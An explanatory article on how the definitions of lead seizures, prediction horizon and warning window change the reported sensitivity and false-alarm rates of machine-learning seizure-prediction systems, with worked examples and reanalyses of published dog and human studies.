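# How the definitions of lead seizure, prediction horizon and warning window can inflate the reported performance of seizure-prediction AI

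## What a seizure-prediction system does and how its warnings are scored

A seizure-prediction system reads signals from the brain or body of a person with epilepsy and raises a warning when a seizure is likely to start soon. Most recent systems are machine-learning models. Researchers train a model on recordings that contain seizures, test it on other recordings and publish a score, which usually combines the share of seizures it predicted with the number of false warnings. The score depends on the quality of the model and on several definitions that the researchers choose: which seizures count, how much notice a warning must give, how long it stays valid, and which parts of the recording are left out.

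### Seizures and the trouble with not knowing

A seizure is a short episode in which a group of brain cells discharges excessively. Depending on where in the brain the discharge begins, a seizure can be anything from a lapse of attention or a single muscle jerk to a long convulsion of the whole body with loss of consciousness. Epilepsy is the condition of having repeated seizures. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Epilepsy* (2024) that around 50 million people have epilepsy and that up to 70% of them could live without seizures given the right diagnosis and medicine. Warning systems are mainly for the rest, whose seizures may occur anywhere from less than once a year to several times a day.

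Many of these people spend less than 1% of their time having seizures, but not knowing when the next one will come affects all their other waking hours. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019) makes this point in its account of the first implanted warning device. The danger also depends on when a seizure happens. WHO lists falls, drowning and burns among the preventable causes of death in epilepsy, and a seizure on a sofa seldom leads to any of them. *Seizure Forecasting* (Grzeskowiak and Dumanis, 2021) describes a 2016 survey by the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity, in which an overwhelming majority said unpredictability affected their lives most. In a 2021 survey of 652 patients and caregivers, 74% called a forecasting device extremely important, but the Foundation recruited those respondents through its newsletter and social media,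 so the exact figure deserves little weight.

A seizure warning is useful only if a person or device can act on it. *The seizure prediction characteristic* (Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues, 2003), which set out scoring rules still in wide use, gives the examples of leaving a swimming pool or a busy street. A driver could pull over, and someone with fast-acting medicine could take it. An implant could respond automatically by delivering a drug or electrical stimulation to the part of the brain where the seizure begins. All of these responses have drawbacks when no seizure follows. The person may be frightened or exposed to a drug's side effects unnecessarily, and after enough false alarms may stop taking real warnings seriously.

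### Detection, prediction and forecasting

Detection means noticing a seizure that has already begun. Some wristwatch devices do this by sensing the shaking of a convulsion, so they can alert a caregiver. Kerr, McFarlane and Figueiredo Pucci (2024), in *The present and future of seizure detection, prediction, and forecasting*, also describe the Responsive Neurostimulation System, an implant that picks up the electrical start of a seizure and stimulates the brain to stop it. In October 2026 a University of Pennsylvania team reported that feedback from 13 hospital patients, who answered alerts through a phone app, had cut its detection system's false alarms by about 80% (*Patients Talk Back to Epilepsy Monitors in Real Time, Cutting False Alarms*, 2026). That figure doesn't show how early a device can warn of a seizure.

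Prediction means raising a yes-or-no alarm before a seizure starts. Forecasting instead gives the probability of a seizure over a coming period, such as the next hour or day, and updates it at regular intervals, as a weather service does. *A systematic review of non-invasive biomarkers for seizure forecasting* (Esparza, Hebdon and colleagues, 2026) states that no device on the market predicts seizures. Forecasting has reached the public in a limited way, and *Seizure forecasting* (Andrzejak, Zaveri and colleagues, 2023) mentions a phone app that estimates a user's risk from a seizure diary.

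A forecast of a 30% chance of a seizure is not wrong just because no seizure occurs, so forecasts need a different kind of score from alarms. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a seizure and 0 for none. In practice, researchers often turn forecasts into alarms by choosing a threshold and treating every probability above it as an alarm, which lets them report yes-or-no measures. *Automated algorithms for seizure forecast* (Carmo, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 forecasting studies and found that all of them reported yes-or-no measures, while only eight reported a probabilistic one. A paper with "forecasting" in its title may therefore use the measures of a prediction study. *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* (2026), for instance, evaluates its forecasts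 by seizures caught, false alarms per hour and minutes of warning.

### What the systems read

Most systems use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes. Scalp EEG uses electrodes on the skin and requires no surgery, but the contacts deteriorate. Kerr and colleagues note that tape holds them well for a couple of hours, and that a full day usually requires a stronger adhesive. Sub-scalp devices use thin electrodes under the skin and can record for months. For intracranial EEG, a surgeon places electrodes inside the skull, on or in the brain, where they can stay for years. Some systems use heart rate, sweat or movement in addition to EEG or instead of it.

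Neurologists divide such a recording into four states. The preictal state is the period leading up to a seizure, the ictal state is the seizure itself, the postictal state is the recovery after it, and the interictal state is the ordinary stretch between seizures. A prediction system has to recognise the preictal state.

Experts can mark on the trace where a seizure starts and stops, but Andrzejak and colleagues concede that the field still has no definition of the preictal state. Researchers therefore label a fixed period before each seizure as preictal, for example the last 30 minutes, whether or not the brain changed when that period began. According to Kerr and colleagues, long recordings from implants indicate that many patients enter a state in which a seizure is likely but not guaranteed. If so, some alarms with no seizure after them correctly detect that state, and ordinary scoring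 cannot distinguish them from mistakes.

### Hospital recordings and implant recordings

Much of the evidence comes from hospital monitoring units, where patients stay for about a week, often so that doctors can judge whether surgery would help. Doctors often reduce or withdraw the patients' medicines to capture enough seizures in that time. The best-known example is the *CHB-MIT Scalp EEG Database* (Guttag, 2010), which contains 198 seizures recorded from 22 children and young adults at Children's Hospital Boston for up to several days after their medicines were withdrawn. *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows* (Alasade, Gehani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 prediction studies on public scalp recordings, 13 of which used this database.

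Epilepsy patients have far more seizures during hospital monitoring than they would at home. Winterhalder and colleagues cite a maximum average of 0.15 seizures an hour during monitoring, or 3.6 a day, against about three a month for patients with drug-resistant epilepsy in normal life, a ratio of roughly 36 to 1. Falling drug levels during monitoring also alter the EEG. DiLorenzo and colleagues found that some of the signal features they had hoped to use lost sensitivity as drug levels rose, and they dropped the features that varied with medication.

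Implanted devices, by contrast, record few people for a long time. The main source of such recordings is a trial that the company NeuroVista ran in Melbourne from 2010, in which surgeons placed electrodes under the skulls of 15 adults. *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which enrolled people who had between two and 12 disabling seizures a month. Each participant carried a hand-held unit with a red light for a high likelihood of seizure, white for intermediate and blue for low. The company dissolved after the trial, but researchers have continued to use its recordings, many of which are more than a year long. Six of the 18 studies that Carmo and colleagues reviewed used them.

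When participants in the same trial estimated their seizure rate from memory, their estimates ranged from 0.06 to 13.5 times the rate the implant recorded. Scoring a warning system against a seizure diary can introduce errors of that size.

### One alarm, then a whole day

The prediction horizon, often called the seizure prediction horizon (SPH), is the minimum notice that a warning must give. The warning window, commonly called the seizure occurrence period (SOP), is the period after the horizon in which the seizure must start. If researchers choose a horizon of 5 minutes and a window of 30 minutes, a warning raised at 10:00 is correct only if a seizure starts between 10:05 and 10:35.

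An alarm at 10:00 is a success if a seizure occurs at 10:20. A seizure at 10:03 does not count, because the patient had three minutes' notice and the researchers required five. A seizure at 10:40 is too late to count, although the warning might still have helped someone who got out of the pool at 10:00. *EEG-based Epileptic Prediction via a Two-stage Channel-aware Set Transformer Network* (2025) treats an alarm as false whenever no seizure falls within the warning window, so a seizure at 10:03 or 10:40 counts against the system twice, as a missed seizure and as a false alarm.

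Now extend the example to an invented 24-hour recording with four seizures, at 03:10, 10:20, 16:30 and 21:00, and six warnings.

| Warning | Seizure must start between | Seizure nearest in time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:50 | 02:55 and 03:25 | 03:10 | Correct |
| 07:00 | 07:05 and 07:35 | None close | False |
| 10:00 | 10:05 and 10:35 | 10:20 | Correct |
| 13:15 | 13:20 and 13:50 | None close | False |
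| 16:27 | 16:32 and 17:02 | 16:30 | False: too little notice |
| 19:40 | 19:45 and 20:15 | 21:00 | False: the window had closed |

Sensitivity is the number of correctly predicted seizures divided by the number of scored seizures, here 2 / 4, or 50%. With several patients, it can be calculated over all seizures together or for each patient and then averaged. For one group of 20 patients, *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* reports that 69 of 100 seizures were predicted and that mean sensitivity was 74.2%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the mean gives a patient with two seizures the same weight as a patient with ten.

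The false prediction rate is the number of wrong warnings divided by the hours of recording. Here it is 4 / 24, or about 0.17 an hour. It has to appear next to sensitivity because the two rise together. Most systems compute a number from the signal and sound the alarm when it crosses a threshold. With a low enough threshold, the system will catch every seizure but also give constant false alarms.

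The share of alarms that are false depends on how often seizures occur as well as on the false-alarm rate. Winterhalder and colleagues calculated this share for a rate of 0.15 false alarms an hour. In a monitoring unit, where seizures occur at about the same rate, half of all alarms would be false even if the system caught every seizure. For a patient at home with three seizures a month, 97% would be false.

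Time in warning is the fraction of the recording during which a warning is on. If each warning lasts from the alarm until the window closes, the six warnings take up 6 × 35 = 210 minutes of the day's 1,440, or 14.6%. Counting only the 30-minute windows gives 12.5%. Time in warning reflects how long warnings last, whereas the false prediction rate only counts them. A single alarm that stayed on from morning until midnight would be useless, yet it would add at most one false prediction. The measure suits devices like NeuroVista's, whose warning lights stay on for varying periods. According to figures collected by Carmo and colleagues, the trial's participants spent 23% of their time under a high-likelihood warning once the device was advising them.

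### What researchers have to fix before they can score anything

The same six alarms could earn a different table. With a two-minute horizon the 16:27 warning would be correct, and with a 90-minute window so would the one at 19:40. A score for any system presupposes a choice on each of these points:

- The seizure-free interval: how long a person must go without a seizure before the next one counts as a lead seizure, meaning the first of a possible cluster. The NeuroVista team used eight hours.
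- The prediction horizon: the least notice that a warning may give, 5 minutes in the example.
- The warning window: how long after the horizon a seizure may start and still count, 30 minutes in the example.
- The preictal window: the stretch before each seizure that carries the label "pre-seizure" when researchers train or test the model. *CG-MambaNet* (2026), a recent model, uses 30 minutes.
- The interictal data and the excluded zone: how far from any seizure a recording must be to count as ordinary, and how much in between goes unscored. *CG-MambaNet* leaves a buffer of four hours on either side.
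- The unit of counting: whole seizures and whole warnings (event-level scoring), or short pieces of recording, often a few seconds long, that the model classified correctly (segment-level scoring).
- The rule for repeated alarms: whether a second alarm during an active warning counts again, extends the warning or changes nothing.

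## Lead seizures: how long a seizure-free interval makes a seizure count as new

People with epilepsy often have seizures in clusters, with several in hours or days and then none for weeks. To test whether a system can predict the start of a cluster, researchers score it only on lead seizures, meaning seizures that follow a seizure-free interval of at least a stated length, T. The definition doesn't set a value for T, so two teams can score the same recording on quite different sets of seizures.

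After two weeks without a seizure, a hypothetical patient has seizures on Monday at 06:00, 07:30, 12:30 and 22:00, and one more on Friday at 09:00. The gaps before the last four are 1.5, 5, 9.5 and 83 hours. In this example, a prediction system correctly warns of the seizures at 07:30, 12:30 and 22:00 and misses the other two.

| Seizure-free interval (T) | Lead seizures | Predicted | Sensitivity |
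|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 3 days | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The system gave no warning before Monday's seizures began or before the separate seizure on Friday, yet a researcher who set the required seizure-free interval, T, at 60 minutes could report that it predicted most seizures.

### Why later seizures in a cluster are easier to predict

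One seizure makes another more likely soon afterwards. *Novel insights into the dynamics of intractable human epilepsy* (Osorio, Frei and colleagues, 2008) reports a raised probability of seizures in the 30 minutes before and after a seizure, in people whose doctors had reduced their medicines. It also reports that the longer a patient had gone without a seizure, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be. A rule could use both patterns without any EEG data, by predicting a higher risk soon after a seizure and a lower risk after a long seizure-free interval.

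EEG recorded in the hours after a seizure can also make a prediction system look better than it is. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An end-to-end seizure prediction approach using long short-term memory network*, trained a neural network to tell preictal from interictal EEG and then ran it on the hours after seizures in seven patients. In the first hour, the network classified most of the EEG as preictal. In four of the patients, it still classified more than 70% as preictal in the third hour. A system built on such a network would keep its warning on for hours after every seizure. If another seizure came in that time, the warning would count as a success, although the network may only have detected the brain's recovery from the previous one.

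Wu and colleagues regarded this as a source of false alarms and added a third category, postictal, for the network to learn. But their seizure-free interval was 60 minutes, and they labelled the 60 minutes before each lead seizure as preictal. If a seizure comes 65 minutes after another, nearly all of its "preictal" hour falls within the hour of recovery from the earlier one.

Clustering helps any forecaster, even one with no skill. For that reason, Acharya, Conrad and colleagues (2025) did not shuffle the recording to build the chance-level baseline in *Multiscale predictive modeling robustly improves the accuracy of pseudo-prospective seizure forecasting*, since shuffling would break up the clusters. A warning inside a cluster also usually tells patients something they already have reason to suspect, because they have just had a seizure.

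### Values from one hour to three days

Teams have applied different intervals to the same CHB-MIT scalp recordings. Wu and colleagues used 60 minutes, while *Bridging the Gap Between Patient-specific and Patient-independent Seizure Prediction via Knowledge Distillation* (2022) used 4 hours. The 2022 paper notes that the field has no agreed definition of a lead seizure, and that some researchers deliberately choose their definition to show better performance.

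According to DiLorenzo and colleagues, the NeuroVista group used its 8-hour interval throughout the human trial. In the monthly counts that decided who could enrol, any run of seizures less than eight hours apart counted as one. After surgery, the team collected recordings until the patient had had five lead seizures in a single month, and then trained the patient's personal algorithm. The same research group later switched to 4 hours for the Melbourne recordings, as Chen, Shiao and Cherkassky (2021) report in *Online Prediction of Lead Seizures from iEEG Data* (iEEG is intracranial EEG). *Human Intracranial EEG Quantitative Analysis and Automatic Feature Learning* (2019) also used 4 hours, for three patients whose recordings had been used in a 2016 public contest on the data-science site Kaggle.

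The interval varies most among studies of one set of dog recordings. Dogs naturally develop epilepsy that resembles the human disease, and the NeuroVista implant recorded several of them for around a year each. *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy* (Howbert, Patterson and colleagues, 2014) and *Forecasting Seizures Using Intracranial EEG Measures and SVM* (Brinkmann, Patterson and colleagues, 2015), written by overlapping teams, both used 4 hours. Chen and colleagues attribute an interval of 80 minutes to a study by Assi and colleagues, which did not state one explicitly. Chen and colleagues used 3 days, 72 times as long as Wu's 60 minutes.

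In a 2025 study of hospital recordings, Acharya and colleagues used a seizure-free interval of 8 hours. *Individualized Seizure Cluster Prediction Using Machine Learning and Chronic Ambulatory Intracranial EEG* found cutoffs from 2 to 24 hours in the literature on seizure clusters, chose 24 hours because it was widely used, and repeated its analyses with an 8-hour cutoff to check whether the results held.

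Few authors explain why they chose a particular interval. Chen and colleagues found no explanation in any of the earlier dog or NeuroVista studies they compared. The review *Seizure Clusters* gives a medical argument for eight hours. Seizures that recur within that time are more likely to start from the same place in the brain, so they are probably not independent. This supports eight hours as a minimum, but it doesn't show that seizures 10 or 20 hours apart are independent.

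Clinical definitions of a seizure cluster don't settle how long the seizure-free interval should be either. Most count seizures within a period instead of measuring the gap between them. The same review lists more than three in 24 hours, two or more in 24 hours, and more than two in six hours. Two seizures ten hours apart form one cluster if the definition is two or more in 24 hours, but both are lead seizures if the required seizure-free interval is 4 or 8 hours. *Recognizing seizure clusters in the community* (2022), an article funded by the drug maker Neurelis, found no clear consensus among these definitions. *Comparative Analysis of Seizure Clusters in Patients*, a study of one emergency department, used two seizures in 24 hours for adults and two in 12 hours for children, though it noted that a recent expert group had rejected any strict time limit.

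The interval also affects which subjects qualify for a study. Acharya and colleagues included only patients with at least ten lead seizures, which few people in their database had. Brinkmann and colleagues excluded three of eight dogs because each had fewer than five. A shorter interval lets more subjects meet such minimums, including some whose many "lead" seizures belong to a few long clusters.

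### The same warnings, scored two ways

Howbert and colleagues measured most clearly how the definition of a lead seizure affects a score, because they changed nothing else. They used three dogs that had enough seizures to analyse. For each minute of EEG, a program calculated the strength of the signal in six frequency bands at 16 electrodes. The team then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to separate the 90 minutes before every seizure from the rest of the recording, and tested it on parts of the recording not used for training.

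Each warning lasted 90 minutes, and another warning within that time extended it. A warning counted only if it began at least five minutes before the seizure. The researchers adjusted the alarm threshold until warnings filled a chosen share of the recording. They then used the same warnings to calculate sensitivity for all seizures and for lead seizures with T = 4 hours.

| Dog | All seizures | Lead seizures | Time in warning | Sensitivity, all | Sensitivity, lead |
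|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 002 | 27 | 27 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 002 | 27 | 27 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 004 | 15 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 004 | 15 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 007 | 83 | 18 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 007 | 83 | 18 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

The sensitivity on all seizures is a weighted average. If f is the share of seizures that are lead, then

S(all) = f × S(lead) + (1 − f) × S(later).

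For dog 007, f is 18/83, or about 0.22, so the overall result depends mostly on the 65 later seizures. Converting the fractions back into counts shows that, at a time in warning of 0.3, the system predicted 74 of the 83 seizures but only 10 of the 18 lead ones. It therefore predicted 64 of the 65 later seizures, or 98%. At 0.1, it predicted 63 seizures, of which four were lead seizures and 59 were later ones, or 91% of the later seizures. Reducing the time in warning by two-thirds meant the system missed six of the ten lead seizures it had predicted, but only five of the 64 later ones.

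Dog 004 shows the same pattern with smaller numbers. At 0.3, the system predicted all seven later seizures but only four of the eight lead seizures.

Pooled across the three dogs at 0.3, the system predicted 105 of 125 seizures (84%) but only 34 of 53 lead seizures (64%). Dog 007's results on all seizures beat a matched chance predictor at all seven warning times tested. On lead seizures alone, dog 007's results beat chance at only one warning time, and dog 004's at none. Howbert and colleagues point out that this is partly because there are fewer events, since with only eight lead seizures even a fairly good system could fail to reach statistical significance. But having fewer events doesn't explain the drop in sensitivity in dog 007, where performance was nearly perfect on later seizures and mediocre on lead seizures.

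Dog 002's score did not change, but this offers little reassurance because the 4-hour interval excluded none of its seizures. All 27 came at least four hours after the one before, so all counted as lead seizures, yet they fell into only five clusters.

How many seizures the interval removes therefore depends heavily on the animal. Brinkmann and colleagues applied T = 4 hours to five dogs, which left 27 of 29 seizures in one dog and 18 of 104 in another. They reported sensitivity on lead seizures only, and it was lowest for the dog with 18 of 104, at 0.46 with one set of EEG features and 0.30 with another. This dog is very probably Howbert's dog 007, since the two recordings have almost the same length. When Howbert counted all seizures, dog 007 had the best results of the three dogs in that study.

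### A rule that misses every first seizure

Chen and colleagues argue that 4 hours is too short. Their clearest case is a dog labelled L2, which had 45 seizures in 475 days, grouped in eight clusters usually one to two months apart. One cluster in June 2010 had seven seizures at intervals of 5 to 12 hours, so all seven count as lead seizures if the required seizure-free interval is 4 hours. Across the whole record, 40 of L2's 45 seizures are lead seizures with a 4-hour interval, but only eight are with a 3-day interval, matching the eight clusters.

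The researchers chose 3 days after examining how seizures clustered in four dogs. Most clusters lasted one or two days and the longest lasted up to four, while the average time between lead seizures ranged from 17 to 63 days across the dogs.

Chen and Cherkassky (2020), in *Performance metrics for online seizure prediction*, had already studied how such settings affect scores, and the 2021 paper credits them with a simple test of the 4-hour definition. The test considers a rule that always misses the first seizure of a cluster and correctly predicts all the others. A device could come close to this by turning on a warning after any seizure and leaving it on until three days had passed without another. It would need to detect seizures, but it could not predict them from the EEG.

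For L2, the rule catches 32 of the 40 lead seizures, a sensitivity of 0.80. If each of the eight clusters lasts one or two days and is followed by three more days of warning, the warnings cover only 32 to 40 of the 475 days, or about 7% to 8%. Gaps in the recording would raise this share by a few percentage points.

Published systems tested on these dogs with the 4-hour definition reported average sensitivities of 0.60 (Howbert), 0.69 (Brinkmann), about 0.70 (Varatharajah and colleagues) and 0.79 (Nejedly and colleagues), with warnings on for 18% to 30% of the time. The rule seems to match or beat all of them, but this compares its result on one dog with averages over several. Howbert's results for dog 002, which had 27 lead seizures in five clusters, allow a fairer comparison. The rule would catch 22 of those seizures, or 0.81, whereas Howbert's system caught 0.74 with warnings on for 30%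 of the recording.

Chen and colleagues also claim that the rule would reach 0.75 to 0.80 on this dataset generally, since clusters contain four to six seizures each. The counts don't support this, because the estimate depends on every later seizure in a cluster counting as a lead seizure with a 4-hour seizure-free interval. That is nearly true for L2 but far from true for other dogs. The next table combines Chen's seizure totals and 3-day counts with Brinkmann's 4-hour counts, matching the dogs by length of recording and number of seizures.

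| Dog | All seizures | Lead at 4 hours | Lead at 3 days | Rule's sensitivity at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 45 | 40 | 8 | 0.80 |
| L7 | 105 | 18 | 8 | 0.56 |
| M3 | 29 | 27 | 22 | 0.19 |
| P2 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 0.38 |

The last column is 1 minus the ratio of clusters to lead seizures at the 4-hour interval. Its average is 0.48, well below what the published systems achieved. For L7, the 4-hour interval had already removed 87 of the 105 seizures, so they could not raise the rule's score. M3's seizures hardly cluster, so the rule can catch almost none of them.

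The criticism is therefore right about L2 but overstated for the dataset as a whole. In a dog like L2, a published sensitivity of 0.75 or 0.80 at T = 4 hours is no evidence that a system can foresee the start of a cluster, although the same sensitivity would be impressive for M3.

Chen and colleagues also compare results across studies, grouped by interval, but the table is too weak to support their view that shorter intervals produce better scores. The studies differed in the number of dogs (three to five), the stretches of recording, the algorithms and the way they set the alarm threshold. Chen and colleagues' own system, scored with a 3-day interval, has a sensitivity of 0.84, higher than all four studies scored with a 4-hour interval, which is the opposite of the pattern they describe.

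The table's row for Howbert's system at 80 minutes actually shows Howbert's result for all seizures. The difference in sensitivity, 0.79 against 0.60 at 4 hours, is real, but it is between using no interval and using a 4-hour one. The table also lists an average of 41.7 lead seizures per dog for Assi and colleagues. That is the average for all 125 seizures in Howbert's three dogs, so if an 80-minute interval was applied there, it excluded no seizures.

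### What a strict definition costs

The 3-day interval leaves few lead seizures for testing. After Chen and colleagues set aside two lead seizures per dog for training and ignored the first 50 days after surgery, the test periods contained 4, 5, 16 and 3 lead seizures. Their system predicted 3, 4, 13 and 3 of them. A system that predicts only half of all lead seizures would have a one in eight chance of matching the perfect score for dog P2, three out of three. For L2, one more miss would have cut sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.50. The pooled result of 23 out of 28 is more reliable, though more than half of those seizures come from M3, the dog with the weakest clustering.

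Fewer lead seizures also give the model fewer examples to learn from, which affects its actual performance as well as its measured score. For L2, the system raised 1.01 false warnings a day after training on two lead seizures and 0.75 after training on five. Some of the improvement from a short interval may therefore be real. But a team can train on many seizures without scoring them all. Howbert and colleagues trained on every seizure and reported lead seizures separately.

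A 3-day interval is impossible on short recordings. The 13 CHB-MIT patients whom Wu and colleagues used have 26 to 68 hours of recording each, so none has the 72 hours needed. With hospital data, researchers must accept a shorter interval or do without lead seizures.

A related problem in long recordings is that seizures may go unrecorded during gaps. About two-thirds of L7's test period consists of gaps, and the single missed seizure came after a gap of two months, so nobody knows whether L7 had another seizure the day before recording resumed. The NeuroVista definition deals with this by requiring eight hours of recorded interictal EEG before a lead seizure. If a definition only requires that no seizure was annotated in the preceding period, a seizure after a gap can count as a lead seizure even if an unrecorded one happened shortly before it.

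The evidence for the 3-day interval is narrow. Chen (2020), in the doctoral dissertation *Applications of Data Analytic Modeling for Seizure Prediction*, reports that one value detected all clusters in all subjects and calls this reliable. But the subjects were dogs, and the 2021 analysis used only four of them. The researchers also derived the interval from the full recordings, including the months on which they later tested the system. This is less of a problem than tuning an alarm threshold on test data, because a longer interval usually makes the task harder, but it means the definition was already fitted to the animals it is applied to.

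In Chen's system, a detected lead seizure ends the warning and puts the system on "high alert" for the length of the seizure-free interval, T, after which prediction resumes. With T at 3 days, prediction stops for three days after each lead seizure. The paper gives no rule for scoring this time, and it calculates time in warning over a net test period that excludes only the gaps.

High alert does not seem to have counted as warning. Dog P2 had 42 days of net test time and 0.73 false warnings a day, each lasting at least four hours, so false warnings alone filled at least 12% of the period. Three high alerts of three days each would add another 21%. Together these exceed the 27% that the paper reports as P2's time in warning. If a user experienced high alert as a warning, which seems likely for someone told to expect more seizures, P2's total time under warning would be about 48%. The same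 calculation gives 49% for M3, and 35% and 37% for the other two.

Excluding the high-alert days from the calculation would also be defensible, because the device makes no predictions on those days. P2's time in warning would then be about 34%. The worst choice is to keep those days in the denominator as if the system had correctly given no warnings. That would lower both the time in warning and the false prediction rate, and would lower them more for subjects with more lead seizures.

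Even a team that never suspends its predictor must decide whether a warning before a later seizure in a cluster counts as correct, counts as false or is excluded. Howbert and colleagues reported a single false-warning rate for both all-seizure and lead-seizure scoring, and they counted a warning as false only if no seizure occurred during it. Under this scoring, a system that relies on clustering is not penalized for warnings before later seizures in a cluster, even when sensitivity is reported on lead seizures alone.

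Excluding the later seizures in a cluster also excludes some dangerous ones. *Seizure Clusters, Seizure Severity Markers, and SUDEP Risk* examined 112 clusters of convulsive seizures in 105 hospital patients (SUDEP is sudden unexpected death in epilepsy). The clusters contained 285 seizures, so 173, or 61%, were not the first in their cluster. Of all 285 seizures, 65% were followed by a flattening of brain activity and 13% by a temporary stop in breathing after the convulsion. *Evidence for long memory in focal seizure duration*, which used long-term implant recordings, found that the last seizure was the longest in an average of 42% of clusters, ranging from 15% to 83% between patients.

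Doctors treat seizure clusters as emergencies in their own right. *Outpatient management of prolonged seizures and seizure clusters to prevent progression* (Pina-Garza, Chez and colleagues, 2024) gives an expert group's recommendations for treating them outside hospital before they become more serious. A device that showed when a cluster was over, or warned that another seizure was an hour away, could help a patient decide whether to take rescue medicine. Predicting later seizures is therefore a legitimate goal, but it is different from predicting lead seizures, and a score that mixes the two doesn't show how well a device does either.

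### Clusters in each patient's own record

The seizure-free interval can also be set separately for each patient, based on their seizure history. *Rhythms in Longitudinal Thalamic Recordings are Linked to Seizure Risk*, which forecasts seizures from recordings of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, takes the logarithm of every gap between a patient's seizures, so that gaps of minutes and gaps of weeks fit on one scale. It then fits one bell-shaped curve to these values, and then two. If two curves fit better, after a penalty for the added complexity, the study treats the patient as having clusters and drops the seizures that belong to the curve with the shorter gaps. If one curve is enough, it keeps every seizure.

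This solves the problem that the same interval meant very different things for dogs L2 and M3. It also needs a good number of seizures per person and an accurate record of their timing. The thalamic study relied on patients' own reports, and had to discard any seizure reported within ten minutes of another because some participants had logged the same seizure more than once. An unreported seizure would do more harm than a duplicate, because it would lengthen the recorded gap before the next seizure and could make that one look like a lead seizure.

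Human recordings support the claim that seizures cluster, but they do not support a universal 3-day seizure-free interval. Karoly, Nurse and colleagues (2017), in *Bursts of seizures in long-term recordings of human focal epilepsy*, found bursts throughout their group of patients with implants. *Methods for the Detection of Seizure Bursts in Epilepsy* examined one patient closely and found about 16 seizures per burst, each lasting around six seconds, with an average of 109 seconds between them. A whole burst took 27 minutes. For that patient, even a 60-minute interval would reduce each burst to a single event, though it might miss any slower clustering over days.

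In the hospital clusters of convulsive seizures, the median gap between seizures was 3.8 hours and the longest was almost 24. Slightly under half of the later seizures came more than four hours after the previous one, so each of those would count as a new lead seizure at T = 4 hours. These patients were in monitoring units, and only 15% had a known history of clusters, so the proportion may not apply to seizures at home. But it is directly relevant to hospital recordings like CHB-MIT, which much of the prediction literature relies on. A 4-hour interval has been among the stricter choices for those recordings.

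## Prediction horizon: how much notice a warning must give

A system can correctly anticipate a lead seizure and still give its warning too late to help anyone. The prediction horizon, or minimum notice, stops such warnings from counting. Winterhalder and colleagues introduced it in 2003. Maiwald, Winterhalder and colleagues (2004), in *Comparison of three nonlinear seizure prediction methods*, gave the scoring rule that many later papers cite. If a is the time from the alarm to the seizure, h the horizon and w the length of the warning window, a prediction is correct when

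h < a ≤ h + w.

The rule guarantees time to act and separates predicting a seizure from detecting one that has already begun. If h is zero, an alarm at onset counts as a prediction, so a fast seizure detector could score well without giving any advance warning.

### How much notice each response needs

Maiwald and colleagues tied the horizon to what happens after the alarm. Electrical stimulation acts quickly and may need only a few seconds. A drug takes longer because it has to pass from the blood into the brain. If the alarm only warns the patient, they thought tens of seconds would be enough to leave a dangerous situation, though this seems optimistic for someone who is swimming.

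The right horizon depends on the response to the warning, so both Freiburg papers recommended testing a system over a range of horizons. Winterhalder and colleagues nevertheless fixed the horizon at 5 seconds in their published curves, a value that suits only an automatic implant.

Later studies mostly choose a single horizon. *SpikeEEGNet* (2026) uses 1 minute, and *EEG-based Epileptic Prediction via a Two-stage Channel-aware Set Transformer Network* uses 3. In that time a person could sit down or step away from a hot stove, but a driver might not find a place to stop. *A Generalised Seizure Prediction with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) uses 5 minutes, which would usually be enough to pull over. *Removing artefacts and periodically retraining improve performance of neural network-based seizure prediction* (Lopes, Leal and colleagues, 2023) uses 10 minutes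 so that a patient could take a drug to suppress the seizure. Chen and colleagues used 30 minutes, the top of the range they describe as typical. That might also give someone time to get home.

More notice also has drawbacks. The patient waits longer in fear, and the brain may not show any change that early. Lopes and colleagues suggest the lack of early change as one reason why, for six of their 41 patients, neither their models nor two earlier ones beat chance.

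With a long horizon, the time a patient spends under warning also depends on whether the horizon is counted. Schelter, Winterhalder and colleagues (2007), in *Seizure prediction*, considered a system with two false alarms a day, a 4-hour horizon and a 2-hour warning window. If only the windows count, the patient spends 4 hours a day (16.7%) waiting for seizures that never come. If the horizons count too, the figure is 12 hours (50%). They preferred the lower figure, reasoning that the patient does not expect a seizure during the horizon, but this holds only if the patient can trust that no seizure will come before the window opens.

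### What a longer horizon does to the score

Suppose a system raises one alarm before each of nine seizures and none before a tenth. The nine alarms come 10 seconds, 40 seconds, and 2, 4, 7, 12, 18, 25 and 33 minutes before onset. The warning window is always 30 minutes.

| Horizon | When an alarm counts | Seizures predicted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 seconds to about 30 minutes before | 8 of 10 | 1 |
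| 1 minute | 1 to 31 minutes before | 6 of 10 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 5 to 35 minutes before | 5 of 10 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 10 to 40 minutes before | 4 of 10 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes before | 1 of 10 | 8 |

Sensitivity falls from 80% to 10% although the alarms stay the same. The fall is not quite steady, because a longer horizon also allows earlier alarms to count as correct. The alarm 33 minutes before the seizure is too early with a 1-minute horizon but correct with a 5-minute one.

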